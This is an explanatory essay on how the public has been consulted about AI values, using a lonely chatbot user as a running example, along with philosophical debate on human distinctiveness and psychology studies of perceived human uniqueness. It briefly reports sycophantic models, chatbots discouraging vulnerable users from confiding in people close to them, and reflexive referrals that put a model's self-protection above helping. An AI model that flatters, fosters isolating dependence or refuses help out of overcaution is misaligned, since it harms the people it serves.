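# Which human values AI should serve, and how the public has been asked

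## What is being decided when the public is asked about AI's values?

Public input into AI values means asking people outside the AI industry how AI systems should behave and what they should be for. Since 2018, companies, universities and governments have sought this input through surveys, interviews, deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies. Most of the recent efforts concern large language models, which are programs that learn to produce language from very large collections of text, and the chatbots that companies build on them, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. People disagree about which values should guide these systems and about where the discussion should begin, since some would start from what makes human beings distinctive.

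Every chatbot company has to decide, for example, whether its chatbot should say it cares about a user who writes that nobody has called him in weeks.

OpenAI leans towards no. Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour and policy there, wrote in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that the company wants ChatGPT to be warm without seeking an emotional bond or presenting itself as having feelings. Anthropic comes closer to yes. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lets Claude give emotional support, provided it also shows that it cares about the person having other sources of support. But it rules out even white lies, so Claude may say "I care about you" only if it is true, and Anthropic describes itself as deeply uncertain about Claude's moral status. Microsoft is the strictest. Its draft code of September 2026 states that its models "are not conscious" and should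 not claim feelings, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

Engineers could build any of these chatbots. Jang writes that how alive a model seems depends a good deal on which examples and what tone a company reinforces after the model has learnt to predict text. OpenAI also told Axios, in *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025), that it can train warmth separately from sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Researchers can also measure a chatbot's effects on its users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users send messages that suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though this doesn't show how much of that attachment is harmful. If an experiment found that warmer replies leave people less lonely tonight but more dependent in six months, the company would still have to decide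 how much dependence to accept in exchange for comfort, and whether a comforting sentence that may be false is acceptable at all. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in matters of ethics.

Users don't settle it either, because they disagree. One reader replied to Jang that people in such relationships are adults who understand what they are doing, and that restraining the chatbot fails to protect them and diminishes the innovation the company claims to champion. When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o, an older and notably agreeable model, some of its remaining users protested that the newer model discouraged the bonds they had formed. Fortune (2026) put GPT-4o's remaining users at roughly 100,000 a day. TechRadar's *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality*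 argues instead that reminders that ChatGPT is not a person may be awkward, but some users need them, and that companies should have designed for attachment from the start.

### How a developer shapes the reply

Much of a chatbot's manner comes from human ratings. A company pays people to compare two answers to the same message and mark the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict the raters' choices. In the standard formula, a lead of about 1.1 points predicts that three raters in four will pick the higher-scoring answer. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. If raters tend to like "I care about you", the chatbot will produce more of it, even if nobody at the company decided that it should. The score doesn't record raters' reasons, so a rater who found the sentence kind counts the same as one who merely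 found it well phrased.

Companies also write behaviour documents, which state how their models should act. OpenAI released the first draft of its document, the Model Spec, in May 2024; Anthropic calls its document a constitution. In training, Anthropic has its model criticise and revise its own answers using the written principles (Fortune, 2026), so that the company need not rely on human ratings alone. OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for human readers, and trains and tests its models against it.

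The two companies also differ on how much to fix in advance. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to rules, and one of their reasons applies to the lonely man. A model that learns always to recommend professional help when emotions come up, even when this doesn't help the person, might come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping. They acknowledge that outsiders find judgement harder to predict and check than rules.

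Another decision is the default settings, meaning what the chatbot does when nobody has told it otherwise. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. The few rules at the top bind everyone and mostly forbid things, such as helping with serious violence. Below them come OpenAI's other rules, then the instructions of developers (the businesses and programmers who build products on the model), then those of users, and finally guidelines on matters like tone, which a user can override just by how he writes. Anthropic has a similar but looser ordering. A business may give Claude a name and a personality, but it may not have Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. The man who writes at night and has never changed a setting gets whatever the company and the app's maker chose.

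None of these tools works perfectly. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT should treat the question of whether it is conscious as open, but Jang admitted that at the time it often just answered "no". According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic's internal think tank told a Harvard audience that he would not claim Claude follows the constitution every time. So a member of the public who gets a sentence into a behaviour document changes what the developer is aiming for, but may not change what the chatbot does.

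### Who decides now

Most of the people who decide what values an AI model should have work for the company that makes it. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. Anthropic's constitution has two lead authors, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and lists several Claude models among its contributors. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Another reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, pointed out that Anthropic does not present the document as a constitution in the legal sense, one that flows "from the governed".

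Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a small number of people make many of the consequential choices in developing an AI system, from whether to build it, to how to collect and label the data, to what the training should reward. They say the public could have a say at each of these points. Most people have no view on a model's architecture, but they may well have one on its energy use or on whether anyone can explain its decisions.

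One reason to involve outsiders is that companies may profit from manipulating users. A chatbot that professes to care may keep people coming back, and Anthropic has warned that business incentives could lead companies to exploit users' emotions. Public consultation is one possible check, but there are others. *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, proposes that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, which would bind the company to standards that governments have already agreed on.

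### Values, preferences and opinions

"Asking people about their values" can mean asking about their preferences, opinions or values, and which one is meant affects what a company would build. A preference ranks one option above another, for whatever reason. An opinion is a person's answer to a particular question at a particular time. A value is something a person thinks is worth pursuing or protecting, and it gives reasons for many particular choices.

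When the man whose phone doesn't ring is shown two replies and ranks "I care about you" above "I'm a program, but I can listen", he is expressing a preference. A week later, a pollster asks him whether companies should let chatbots claim to care about people, and he says no. This is an opinion, and he might answer differently after another week of news. Then an interviewer asks what he was looking for that evening, and after some talk he says that he wants to matter to somebody who could have chosen to be elsewhere. This is a value, and it also explains why he keeps up with two old colleagues and is thinking of moving nearer his daughter.

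A company could draw three different rules from him, even though he has not contradicted himself. If it trained the chatbot on his ranking, the chatbot would say it cares. If it followed his poll answer, it would ban the sentence. If it tried to serve his value, it might have the chatbot suggest that he call his daughter, which he did not ask for and might resent.

John P. Nelson argues in *What Do We Want From AI?* (2026) that opinions about a new technology can shift quickly as people learn more, while the values behind them tend to stay the same. If he is right, values are a better basis than opinions for rules that have to last. This is plausible, though he gives no figures for it. He recommends starting from what the policy scholar Barry Bozeman, with whom he has written a book on the subject, calls public values, meaning the rights, duties and principles on which a political community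 nearly agrees. In Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, over 90 per cent supported freedom of speech, gender equality and physical safety, and over 80 per cent supported privacy and access to health care.

People who agree on a value in the abstract disagree about what it requires, as Nelson says of fairness. Almost everyone is for honesty and kindness, but the man's message brings the two into conflict. Broad questions therefore tend to produce agreement that gives a developer little guidance, while narrow questions provide guidance but also bring out the disagreement.

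### For the user, for society, or not at all

People discussing AI's values often do not distinguish between what a system should do for its user, what it should do for everyone else, and whether anyone should build it.

When a decision affects only the user, the argument is about autonomy and welfare. Askell and colleagues want Claude to weigh a user's immediate desires, underlying goals and long-term wellbeing, and they accept reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". They acknowledge the danger of paternalism, since Claude has to guess the person's values from a conversation. OpenAI puts more weight on letting users steer the model.

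Society has a stake because many millions of evenings like the man's affect people who were never in the conversation. Jang worries that if people leave listening and soothing to endlessly patient systems, they may come to expect something different of one another. The man's consent does not cover that change. A chatbot could please every one of its users and still leave a country with weaker friendships, which a survey of users' satisfaction alone would not detect. OpenAI treats the benefit of humanity as a goal for the company but does not want its models to pursue it on their own initiative, because it would then be training them to judge which instructions are good for society. The company therefore has to make those judgements itself when it writes the rules.

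Somebody may also think that companies should not sell artificial companions to lonely people at all, however carefully they word the replies. Asking that person to choose between two warm replies gives them no way to say so. Bachmann and colleagues put the question of whether to sell such a product at all first among their decision points, before any data or training. Behaviour documents cover a small part of this question. OpenAI, for instance, rules out using its models for mass surveillance or persecution. Legislatures can act on it, as the US Congress did in 2025 when it banned sharing sexually explicit images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The convenor, the body that organises a public process, usually sets its question and so largely determines which of these matters participants can address.

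### Ways of asking

In a survey, researchers ask many people the same questions and count the answers. Surveys are cheap and can cover whole countries. They record opinions, or preferences if respondents rank options, but respondents have little chance to learn about the topic before answering.

A value interview starts from a particular case. The interviewer, who may be a person or a chatbot, keeps asking what mattered in a choice until the respondent can name it. The resulting answers are more detailed than survey answers but harder to combine across people.

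In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a representative sample before and after deliberation, a discussion in which people hear information and opposing reasons before they judge. Participants don't have to reach agreement. A control group usually answers the same questions without the discussion, so that researchers can separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news.

Members of a citizens' assembly learn about a subject, deliberate over several days and write joint recommendations for the government or other body that convened them.

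All of these depend on who takes part. Self-selection means that people decide for themselves whether to take part, and those who do often differ from those who don't. The readers who wrote to Jang cared a great deal about a chatbot, while someone who uses ChatGPT to fix spreadsheets had no reason to write. The usual remedy is sortition, in which the convenor sends invitations at random, then draws lots among those who accept, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region, education and similar traits. This reduces self-selection but doesn't remove it, because people can still decline, and a group with the right mix of ages may still include a disproportionate number of people who enjoy meetings.

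Nelson favours deliberation because considered positions are less likely to shift. But people who have spent a weekend with experts no longer think quite like the public they were chosen to resemble, so their conclusions are better evidence of what the public might think if it had time to deliberate than of what it thinks now.

### The main processes, 2018 to 2026

- 2018: Researchers led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the Moral Machine experiment, in which visitors to a website chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash.
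- 2019: In Britain the data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, drew on citizens' juries (small relatives of the citizens' assembly) in Coventry and Manchester about when AI decisions need an explanation.
- 2023: OpenAI funded ten teams to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. One of them, the Meaning Alignment Institute, developed value interviews by chatbot. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, asked Americans to help draft a constitution for a model. Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll on chatbots in four countries.
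- 2024: The Belgian government convened a citizens' panel on AI during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Google DeepMind published experiments with an AI mediator that drafts statements for groups who disagree.
- 2025: OpenAI asked people in a range of countries to judge model answers and compared their judgements with the Model Spec.
- 2026: Microsoft opened its draft code to public comment for six weeks. It meant the code to guide the development of models from 2027, as Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported.

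## Should the discussion start from what makes people distinctive?

People disagree about where a public discussion of AI should start. One proposal is to identify what makes human beings distinctive, then build AI systems that protect it. Others would start with human rights, with values a society already shares, or with fair rules for people who may never agree on what makes human beings distinctive.

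### Three meanings of "distinctive"

In this debate, "distinctive" can mean what humans have and other things, such as animals or machines, lack. It can also mean what is essential to being human, whether or not anything else shares it, such as a living body, which oaks also have. Or it can mean what makes one person or culture differ from another, such as a voice, a sense of humour or a way of mourning.

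The meaning of "distinctive" matters even for the man whose phone doesn't ring. Dogs also get lonely, so a list of traits found only in humans might leave out his loneliness, while a list of traits essential to humans could include it. A list of what sets him apart from other people would include that he misses one daughter in particular and hates being fussed over.

The Center for Humane Technology's *Preserving What Makes Us Deeply Human in the Age of AI* (2026) mixes these meanings. The Center, a non-profit that first focused on the harms of social media, names five "pillars" that it believes AI products are eroding: relationships, cognitive capacities, inner worlds, identities and work. It says these make us "deeply, and even uniquely, human". But wolves also have relationships, so relationships may be essential to people without being unique to them. Identity, which for the Center includes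 a person's face and voice, distinguishes one person from another. Mixing the meanings does little harm in a campaign, since all five pillars may deserve protection, but it can make an argument seem valid only because its key term has changed meaning.

### The argument and where it comes from

The case for starting with distinctiveness has three steps:

1. AI should serve what matters most in human life.
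2. What matters most in human life lies in what is distinctively human.
3. So a discussion of AI's values should begin with what is distinctively human.

Most people would accept the first step, although someone worried about farm animals or rivers may ask why AI should serve only human life. The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the other two steps, because the most important subject isn't always the best one to start with. Negotiators, for example, often settle smaller matters first. But most of the dispute is about the second step.

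Aristotle gave the classic version of this approach. A good flute player plays the flute well, and he thought that if human beings have a characteristic work, a good human life consists in doing that work well. To find it, he set aside growth, which plants share, and perception, which animals share, and was left with activity guided by reason. According to course notes from Pomona College, the good life is therefore the one in which reason is present in the highest degree, and reason also governs how far a person develops his other abilities.

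In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, contrasts people with machines rather than with animals. She recalls asking the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in 2023 why he called AI "superhuman" when it lacks empathy and conscious self-reflection. He asked in return whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. She concluded that they disagreed more about human beings than about software. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Vallor objects that this definition removes whatever has no market price from the idea of intelligence. She would have AI fill in tax forms and clean up pollution, and would leave storytelling and the arts to people. Her book *The AI Mirror*, as quoted in Physics World's *Lost in the mirror*, describes the aim as strengthening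 "our humane virtues".

The Catholic Church starts from dignity, the worth that every person has simply as a human being. Pope Leo XIV signed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal teaching letter, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour in the industrial age. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) describes the new encyclical's subject as safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence.

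The teaching that Leo XIV inherited holds that people have worth whatever their abilities. *Dignitas Infinita*, a 2024 declaration by the Vatican's doctrinal office, locates dignity in a person's very being. It rejects the view that only those who can reason have dignity, which would leave out the unborn, dependent old people and people with mental disabilities. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, adds that a person's worth comes from being made in God's image, not from skills or cognitive achievements.

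Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, fits only partly in this group. He is an Oxford philosopher who opposes treating ethics as the maximisation of people's preferences, a habit he finds among AI scientists and economists. He points out that, on that view, feeding a few Christians to the lions could be justified if enough Romans wanted it. People also adapt their preferences to bad circumstances. For example, a man might come to prefer a chatbot because nobody else answers him.

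Tasioulas proposes an ethics with many values and no common scale for ranking them, in which how a decision is made matters as well as its result. Accuracy may be all that matters in diagnosing cancer, but if a robot judge sentenced criminals with less bias than a human, something important might still be lost, because the robot does not take part in the reciprocity between citizens. He also wants people to take part in the decisions and activities that make up their lives. On his account, a drug in the water supply could make everyone content without giving them good lives.

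Tasioulas thinks friendship, play and understanding matter whether or not anything else has them, so his account of them does not need the second step of the argument. He ranks human beings above the other beings we know of only when he discusses dignity. He gives our rational capacities a prominent part in that ranking, and he acknowledges that a generally intelligent machine would make it harder to defend.

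### Distinctive traits need not be good ones

In *Morality* (1972), the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams attacked Aristotle's argument. According to the Pomona College notes, he argued that having sex regardless of the season is distinctively human but has nothing to do with morality, and that developing a fine human power can conflict with decency, as it did when Gauguin left his family to paint. Williams also thought that being helplessly in love is as distinctively human as approving rationally of somebody's character, so it is absurd to insist that reason always come first. A developer who followed Aristotle would build AI to serve the user's reason and might treat the user's longing as a fault to correct.

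Other human specialities are worse. Gilabert, in *Perfectionism and Dignity*, gives the example of deliberately tormenting someone's mind, which perhaps only humans can do.

One reply is to start from human nature without requiring it to be distinctive. Thomas Hurka did this in 1993 in his defence of perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in developing one's human capacities. He counts only properties that are essential to humans and depend on their being alive. His test excludes the human body's ability to block someone's view of the sun, another of Gilabert's examples, because a wall can do that too. It keeps certain bodily capacities and the capacities to form beliefs and act for reasons. This deals with the examples of the seasons and cruelty. But Hurka also rejects the traditional idea that someone who perfects himself must treat others well, so an AI built on his theory might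 make its users healthier and cleverer without making them kinder.

Even a satisfactory list of essential capacities doesn't explain why developing them is good. The philosopher Gwen Bradford calls this the Deep Problem. One answer is that explanation has to stop somewhere in every theory, and that people who think only pleasure is good can't say why it is good either. Shea and Kintz (2022), in *A Thomistic Solution to the Deep Problem for Perfectionism*, accept this as a defence but want a real explanation. They find one in Thomas Aquinas, who held that being and goodness are ultimately the same. On this view, a cheetah running at full speed is more completely a cheetah than one lying on the savanna, and is to that extent better. In the same way, a person who exercises his capacities is more completely human.

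Hurka thinks this "strange doctrine" adds nothing to perfectionism. It answers Bradford's question, but only for someone who accepts the metaphysics, and a convenor could hardly ask a citizens' assembly to do that at the start of its discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* records a broader doubt that any account of human nature both gives plausible results and explains anything.

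Gilabert's own solution, which is more drastic and more convincing, is to drop human nature altogether. In his view, a capacity is worth developing because it is valuable and the person has it, and the fact that it is also human gives no further reason to develop it. He asks whether we might have reason to give ourselves a cat's night vision or a dolphin's sonar. If so, a capacity can be good for a person without belonging to human nature.

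Gilabert uses judgements about good lives to pick out valuable capacities, then uses those capacities to explain why the lives are good. Some critics would call this circular. He replies that the judgements are our evidence for which capacities are valuable, while the capacities explain why the lives are good. That seems right, and doctors reason in much the same way when they infer an illness from the symptoms it causes. But if the convenor followed this approach, she would instead ask people what is valuable in their lives, and it would no longer matter whether the answer is distinctively human.

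### A list that gets shorter

In *A blooming tree*, Schneider describes people telling him, with confidence or in desperation, what finally sets us apart from machines. They name intention, consciousness, morality and worship, among other things. Language used to be a favourite answer, but he counts it among the abilities that no longer set us apart, along with complex mathematics and writing college essays. Psychologists have run experiments on whether news of AI's progress changes which traits people call human. Fletcher points out in *Perfectionist Theories of Well-Being* that if human nature consisted only of capacities unique to us, and none turned out to be unique, there would be no human nature at all.

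Schneider compares the danger to what happened to some English-speaking Christians in the nineteenth century. Country parsons had published popular books presenting the intricacy of plants and animals as God's direct handiwork. When Darwin explained that intricacy differently, many readers lost their whole faith along with the parsons' theory.

Vallor would answer that a machine can match what people produce without having the inner life behind it, as when a chatbot writes a letter of condolence without grieving. If she is right that these systems have no inner life, consciousness stays on the list however capable they become. But she is surer of this than Anthropic is about Claude, and Schneider notes that philosophers don't agree on what consciousness is. That vagueness makes the claim hard to refute, but it also makes it a poor basis for policy.

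Vallor's best example actually suggests that human traits don't have to be unique to matter. She calls Superman an enlarged picture of what we value most in humanity, because he loves, grieves and doubts as we do. But he comes from another planet, and if he can have these traits, they must matter for some reason other than being unique to us. Gilabert takes up a similar point that Robert Nozick made about reasoning. If we found beings on a distant planet who reason as well as we do, it would be odd to conclude that reasoning had stopped being good for us.

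A list of what machines can't do also has the practical problem that it loses an item whenever a machine learns to do it, which may be just when people need to defend it. For example, the Center for Humane Technology wants to protect the slow work of thinking because students can now hand it to a chatbot and copy out the result. Such a list would already exclude that work.

The Catholic position avoids this difficulty because it holds that human worth never depended on comparison, so a machine can't take that worth away. Anyone who follows Nozick also avoids it. Both do so by giving up the claim that our abilities matter because they set us apart.

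### Who gets left out

Lists of the traits that make someone human have often excluded some people. Schneider draws on Sylvia Wynter, who studied colonial cultures and concluded that the "humanity" credited with rights and dignity never included every member of the species. Rulers who wanted land and forced labour also wanted a reason to regard the people they conquered as less than human.

A list of distinctive human features can exclude people even when nobody means it to. Practical reasoning, the ability to decide what to do by weighing reasons, would be on almost any list, and some human beings don't have it. Hurka suggests that we can extend to these "almost-human" individuals some of the responses we owe to others, because they share some of the same features. Gilabert says the label "almost-human" "leaves an awful taste in the mouth".

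The strongest reply is that dignity belongs to persons regardless of their abilities. This view includes every human being, so nobody has to qualify by resembling others. But those who don't believe that God made people in his image will want another foundation for it, and it does little to support the moral standing of animals. Tasioulas thinks human dignity is compatible with a distinct kind of dignity in other creatures. Gilabert rests dignity on a varied set of valuable capacities and doesn't require anyone to have all of them, so a person who can't reason may still have it. Some animals would seem to qualify too, as would a machine that really had such capacities. Readers will disagree about whether that is a merit of the theory or a reason to reject it.

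Schneider proposes that we matter because we matter to ourselves and to each other. Tasioulas discusses a similar idea in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, whose robot narrator, Klara, decides that a person is special because other people love them. Tasioulas asks how love could give worth to someone who didn't already have any, and what would become of the unloved. On Klara's theory, someone nobody loves would be worth less than their neighbours. Schneider's proposal avoids this as long as that person still matters to themselves, though loneliness can weaken that too.

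### Disagreement about human nature

Citizens don't share a theory of human nature that the discussion could start from. Schneider mentions a Confucian story in which a person's value rests on roles and relationships, Indian traditions that seek to rise above individuality, and cultures that trace human value to gifts from local animals or landforms. Vallor and Bengio, who both know the technology well, could not agree on whether a person is more than a machine for completing tasks.

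The political philosopher John Rawls concluded that when reasonable people disagree about ethical truth, a state should not base its decisions on one side's version of it. A company that applies a chatbot's rules to hundreds of millions of people faces much the same difficulty, although those rules are not laws. Tasioulas rightly replies that it is itself an ethical claim to say we owe respect to people who disagree, so nobody avoids taking a stand. But some stands require people to give up more of their beliefs than others. A Confucian, a Catholic and an atheist can all accept that they should treat one another fairly, while at least two of them would have to change their beliefs to accept a single account of what a human being is.

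Defenders of the question can also say that starting with it doesn't commit anyone to an answer. A convenor could ask what makes people distinctive and publish the whole range of replies. This would work well for a survey or seminar but badly for an assembly that has to agree on a recommendation in one weekend, because members might spend all their time on this question.

A discussion that starts from how people and cultures differ would focus on their disagreements. One reason to start there is the Center for Humane Technology's worry that people who rely on AI products to think for them will come to think alike. A developer could respond by letting each user or country shape the system. But some rules have to apply to everyone, including rules about what one user may do to another, and those rules can't be based on differences alone. People within a culture also disagree, so a setting that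 fits a country's traditions may suit a father but not his daughter.

### Other places to start

Nelson, in Issues in Science and Technology, would start the discussion from public values. These need no theory of human nature because their authority comes from agreement. In Bozeman's survey, more than 90 per cent of respondents supported physical liberty, freedom of religion and equal access to civil rights, and more than 80 per cent supported economic opportunity and protection for minority interests. Nelson and Bozeman judge a new technology by nine values: civil liberties, equal rights, democratic governance, the rule of law, national security, public safety, widely shared prosperity, public health and environmental health.

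The figures don't show how Americans would rank two of these values if the two conflicted. Nelson also says that public values are neither universal nor fixed, which is a problem for a product that people use in many countries. A near-consensus can also be wrong, and the few who dissent from it would need some other standard to appeal to.

Human rights could be that standard. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of 1948 came from rival traditions. Jacques Maritain, a Catholic philosopher who took part in the discussions around it, reported that people could agree on the rights as long as nobody asked them why. Rights are also backed by treaties and courts, which is partly why they appeal to the lawyers who want Anthropic to tie its ethical terms to them. Tasioulas agrees that rights are important but denies that they can be the whole of ethics, because AI affects the environment in ways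 that go beyond human interests, and because a good society needs mercy and solidarity, which nobody has a right to.

Martha Nussbaum asks instead what each person is able to do and be. Her list of ten central capabilities includes bodily health, emotions, practical reason, affiliation, play and living in relation to other species, and she thinks a just society brings everyone above a threshold in each. She wants to protect these opportunities and let each person decide whether to use them. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person fasting could choose to eat. She presents the list as a political minimum that people with different religions and philosophies could each endorse for their own reasons, although it resembles an account of what is essential to being human. She has also extended the approach to animals. Its weak point is the choice of capabilities,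 since people who would have written a different list can ask why hers should bind them.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it in. He considered three ways of finding such principles. Designers could look for existing agreement, for instance on human rights. They could ask what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Or they could combine people's actual views through voting and similar methods.

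Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed this in *A matter of principle?* (2025), which argues that developers owe a justification to everyone an AI system affects, and that neither "do what the user intends" nor "helpful, honest and harmless" provides one. They think the right principles are those that a fair process produces. Tasioulas cites Gabriel's 2020 paper as an attempt to apply Rawls's position to AI. He objects that somebody has to defend fairness as a value and that people disagree about what it requires, and this objection applies to the 2025 paper too. A fair process also favours those who can speak in it, which is hard for small children and impossible for animals.

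### One chatbot, several agendas

Suppose a convenor has to ask the public about a companion chatbot that tells the lonely man "I care about you". Her question, and probably the answers she gets, will depend on where she starts the discussion.

If she starts from what humans have and machines lack, the first question is whether a machine can care. People who share Vallor's view will say that it can't, so the sentence is false and the company should remove it. People who share Bengio's view may leave the question open. But whether a chatbot has feelings is a question of fact that no majority can settle. If a future model did have feelings, the objection would no longer apply, even though the man's interests might not have changed.

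If the discussion starts from what is essential to human life, it turns to his needs. The Center for Humane Technology thinks people learn empathy and how to handle conflict through friction with others, which an endlessly agreeable companion removes. It also says that ChatGPT and Character.AI, a companion service, have discouraged vulnerable people from confiding in those close to them. Participants might allow warm language but restrict designs that make a user less likely to ring his daughter. Their decision would depend on evidence of how the designs affect people, which opinions about machine minds can't provide. In a passage from *The AI Mirror* reproduced in Santa Clara University's *Beyond the Reflective Surface*, Vallor writes that when we accept care from a robot, we must ask what has "fallen into the gap" between our lived humanity and the machine.

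A convenor who began with differences between people would ask who wants this sentence and who doesn't. The discussion would probably lead to a setting that lets some users switch affection on and others, who would find it insulting, leave it off. A company might also choose different defaults for different countries.

In the Catholic tradition, the man's worth doesn't depend on whether anyone rings him or whether he can manage without the chatbot. The question becomes what treatment he is owed as a person and who owes it to him, which would bring his family and parish into the discussion. *Antiqua et Nova* says that nobody should misrepresent AI as a person. That would rule out a chatbot that speaks as though it were somebody who loves him, even if he liked it and came to no harm.

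A discussion that started from public values would hardly touch on the sentence, because neither friendship nor love is among the nine values that Nelson and Bozeman list. The participants would discuss public health and safety, and perhaps the privacy of what he types. They might well accept any amount of affection from the chatbot, provided that it deals properly with a user in danger. However, Issues in Science and Technology cites a Pew Research finding that few Americans support using AI for matchmaking or for advice about faith in God. This suggests that many of them think some intimate matters should stay with people, even if the list doesn't include that concern.

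Lawyers starting from human rights would ask whether the company deceives or manipulates the man and what it does with his confessions. They would probably allow an AI to show affection to an adult who knows it is an AI, but would be much stricter about children. Because the man has no right to be loved, they would not consider his loneliness in itself.

Nussbaum's approach includes it again. Her list includes emotions and affiliation, so participants would ask whether he has a real chance of human company and is turning it down, or has no such chance. If he has friends and prefers the chatbot in the evenings, that is his business. If the last bus goes at six and his daughter can't afford the fare, changing the sentence wouldn't help him, and participants might address their recommendation to the council instead of the company.

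Under fair terms, the convenor would first ask whom the chatbot affects. It affects the man and his daughter, and it may affect people who never use it, if neighbours in their town call on each other less. The convenor would then look for a rule that all of them could accept without changing their minds about machines or love. One candidate is a rule that the chatbot makes no claim to feelings unless an adult asks for that style, and says plainly what it is when the user sincerely wants to know. Believers in machine feelings and sceptics could both accept this. People who think nobody should sell artificial companions to the lonely would get the least from it, and they could fairly complain if the convenor had left that option off the agenda.

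## What do people say makes them human, and does AI change the answer?

Philosophers disagree about whether the traits that make humans distinctive are also what matters in human life. Psychologists have studied how ordinary people connect the two, and how news about AI affects the connection. In one set of experiments, people who had just read about progress in AI put more weight on the traits they thought AI lacked. In another, people who had just seen or read about a machine with apparent feelings thought slightly less of other people. Both results matter to anyone consulting the public about AI, because the consultation has to mention AI, and that could affect the answers.

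### Twenty traits and an article about trees

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists at Stanford University, took up the question when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players of the board game Go. They noticed that people who discussed the news tended to turn to what the program still couldn't do. Their paper *The AI Effect* (2023) reports five studies with 5,111 participants. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, describes how they began with a list of 20 human attributes in two groups:

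- Shared with AI: doing computations, using language, implementing rules, forecasting the future, using logic, communicating, recognising faces, remembering things, sensing temperatures and detecting sounds.
- Distinctive to humans: having culture, holding beliefs, having a sense of humour, being moral, being spiritual, having desires, feeling happy, feeling love, having a personality and having relationships.

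As a check on the grouping, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each of the 20. They rated humans higher on all of them, even computation, but the gap was small in the first group and large in the second. So "shared" means only that people at the time thought AI came close to humans, and they may have been wrong about what AI could do.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or an article about the remarkable attributes of trees, with half assigned to each. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes, such as personality, morality and relationships, higher than the tree group did. Santoro and Monin had also expected them to rate the shared attributes, such as logic, lower, but they didn't.

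Further studies tested two other explanations. Reading about any non-human thing as if it were a person might produce the same result, or participants might guess what the researchers hope to find and supply it (demand). Santoro and Monin concluded that neither explained the effect. In the last study they dropped the article and only mentioned that AI was advancing, and the ratings still rose. Monin calls the rise a "bump", but neither he nor Simmons gives its size in points.

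These readers looked for the essence of being human in what AI lacks, much as Aristotle looked for it in what plants and animals lack. But they could only rate traits that two psychologists had chosen, so they couldn't add others, such as grief or looking after one's parents. Calling a trait essential also isn't the same as valuing it, since someone may think desires are essential to human life and wish he had fewer of them.

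### Where people draw the line now

Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin point out that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. They ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened. No direct replication seems to have tested this. The list of distinctively human traits may also have shortened since then. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) compares this risk, which any such list faces, to the "god of the gaps".

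Newer ratings suggest that people still see feeling as human. In late 2024, Pan, Xu and Ward asked 487 teenagers to rate humans and AI from 0 to 10 (*Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*). For planning and acting on purpose, humans averaged 8.4 and AI 4.6. For feeling emotions and sensations, humans averaged 8.7 and AI 2.7, and at least half the teenagers gave AI 1 or less. *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions* reports a similar order, in which people credit language models most readily with capacities of the mind, then the heart, then the body.

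People agree less about how well AI thinks. In Stone's *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (2025), 529 participants rated ChatGPT above infants and animals for thinking, but below adults. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated AI systems in general between inanimate objects and ants for agency, the capacity to plan and act. The different wording may explain much of this, since a chatbot can seem to think well while doing little on its own initiative. Participants in the second study thought ChatGPT no more able to feel pleasure or pain than a rock, yet they held a self-driving Tesla as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. People may therefore see "being moral" as less distinctively human than Santoro and Monin's list suggests.

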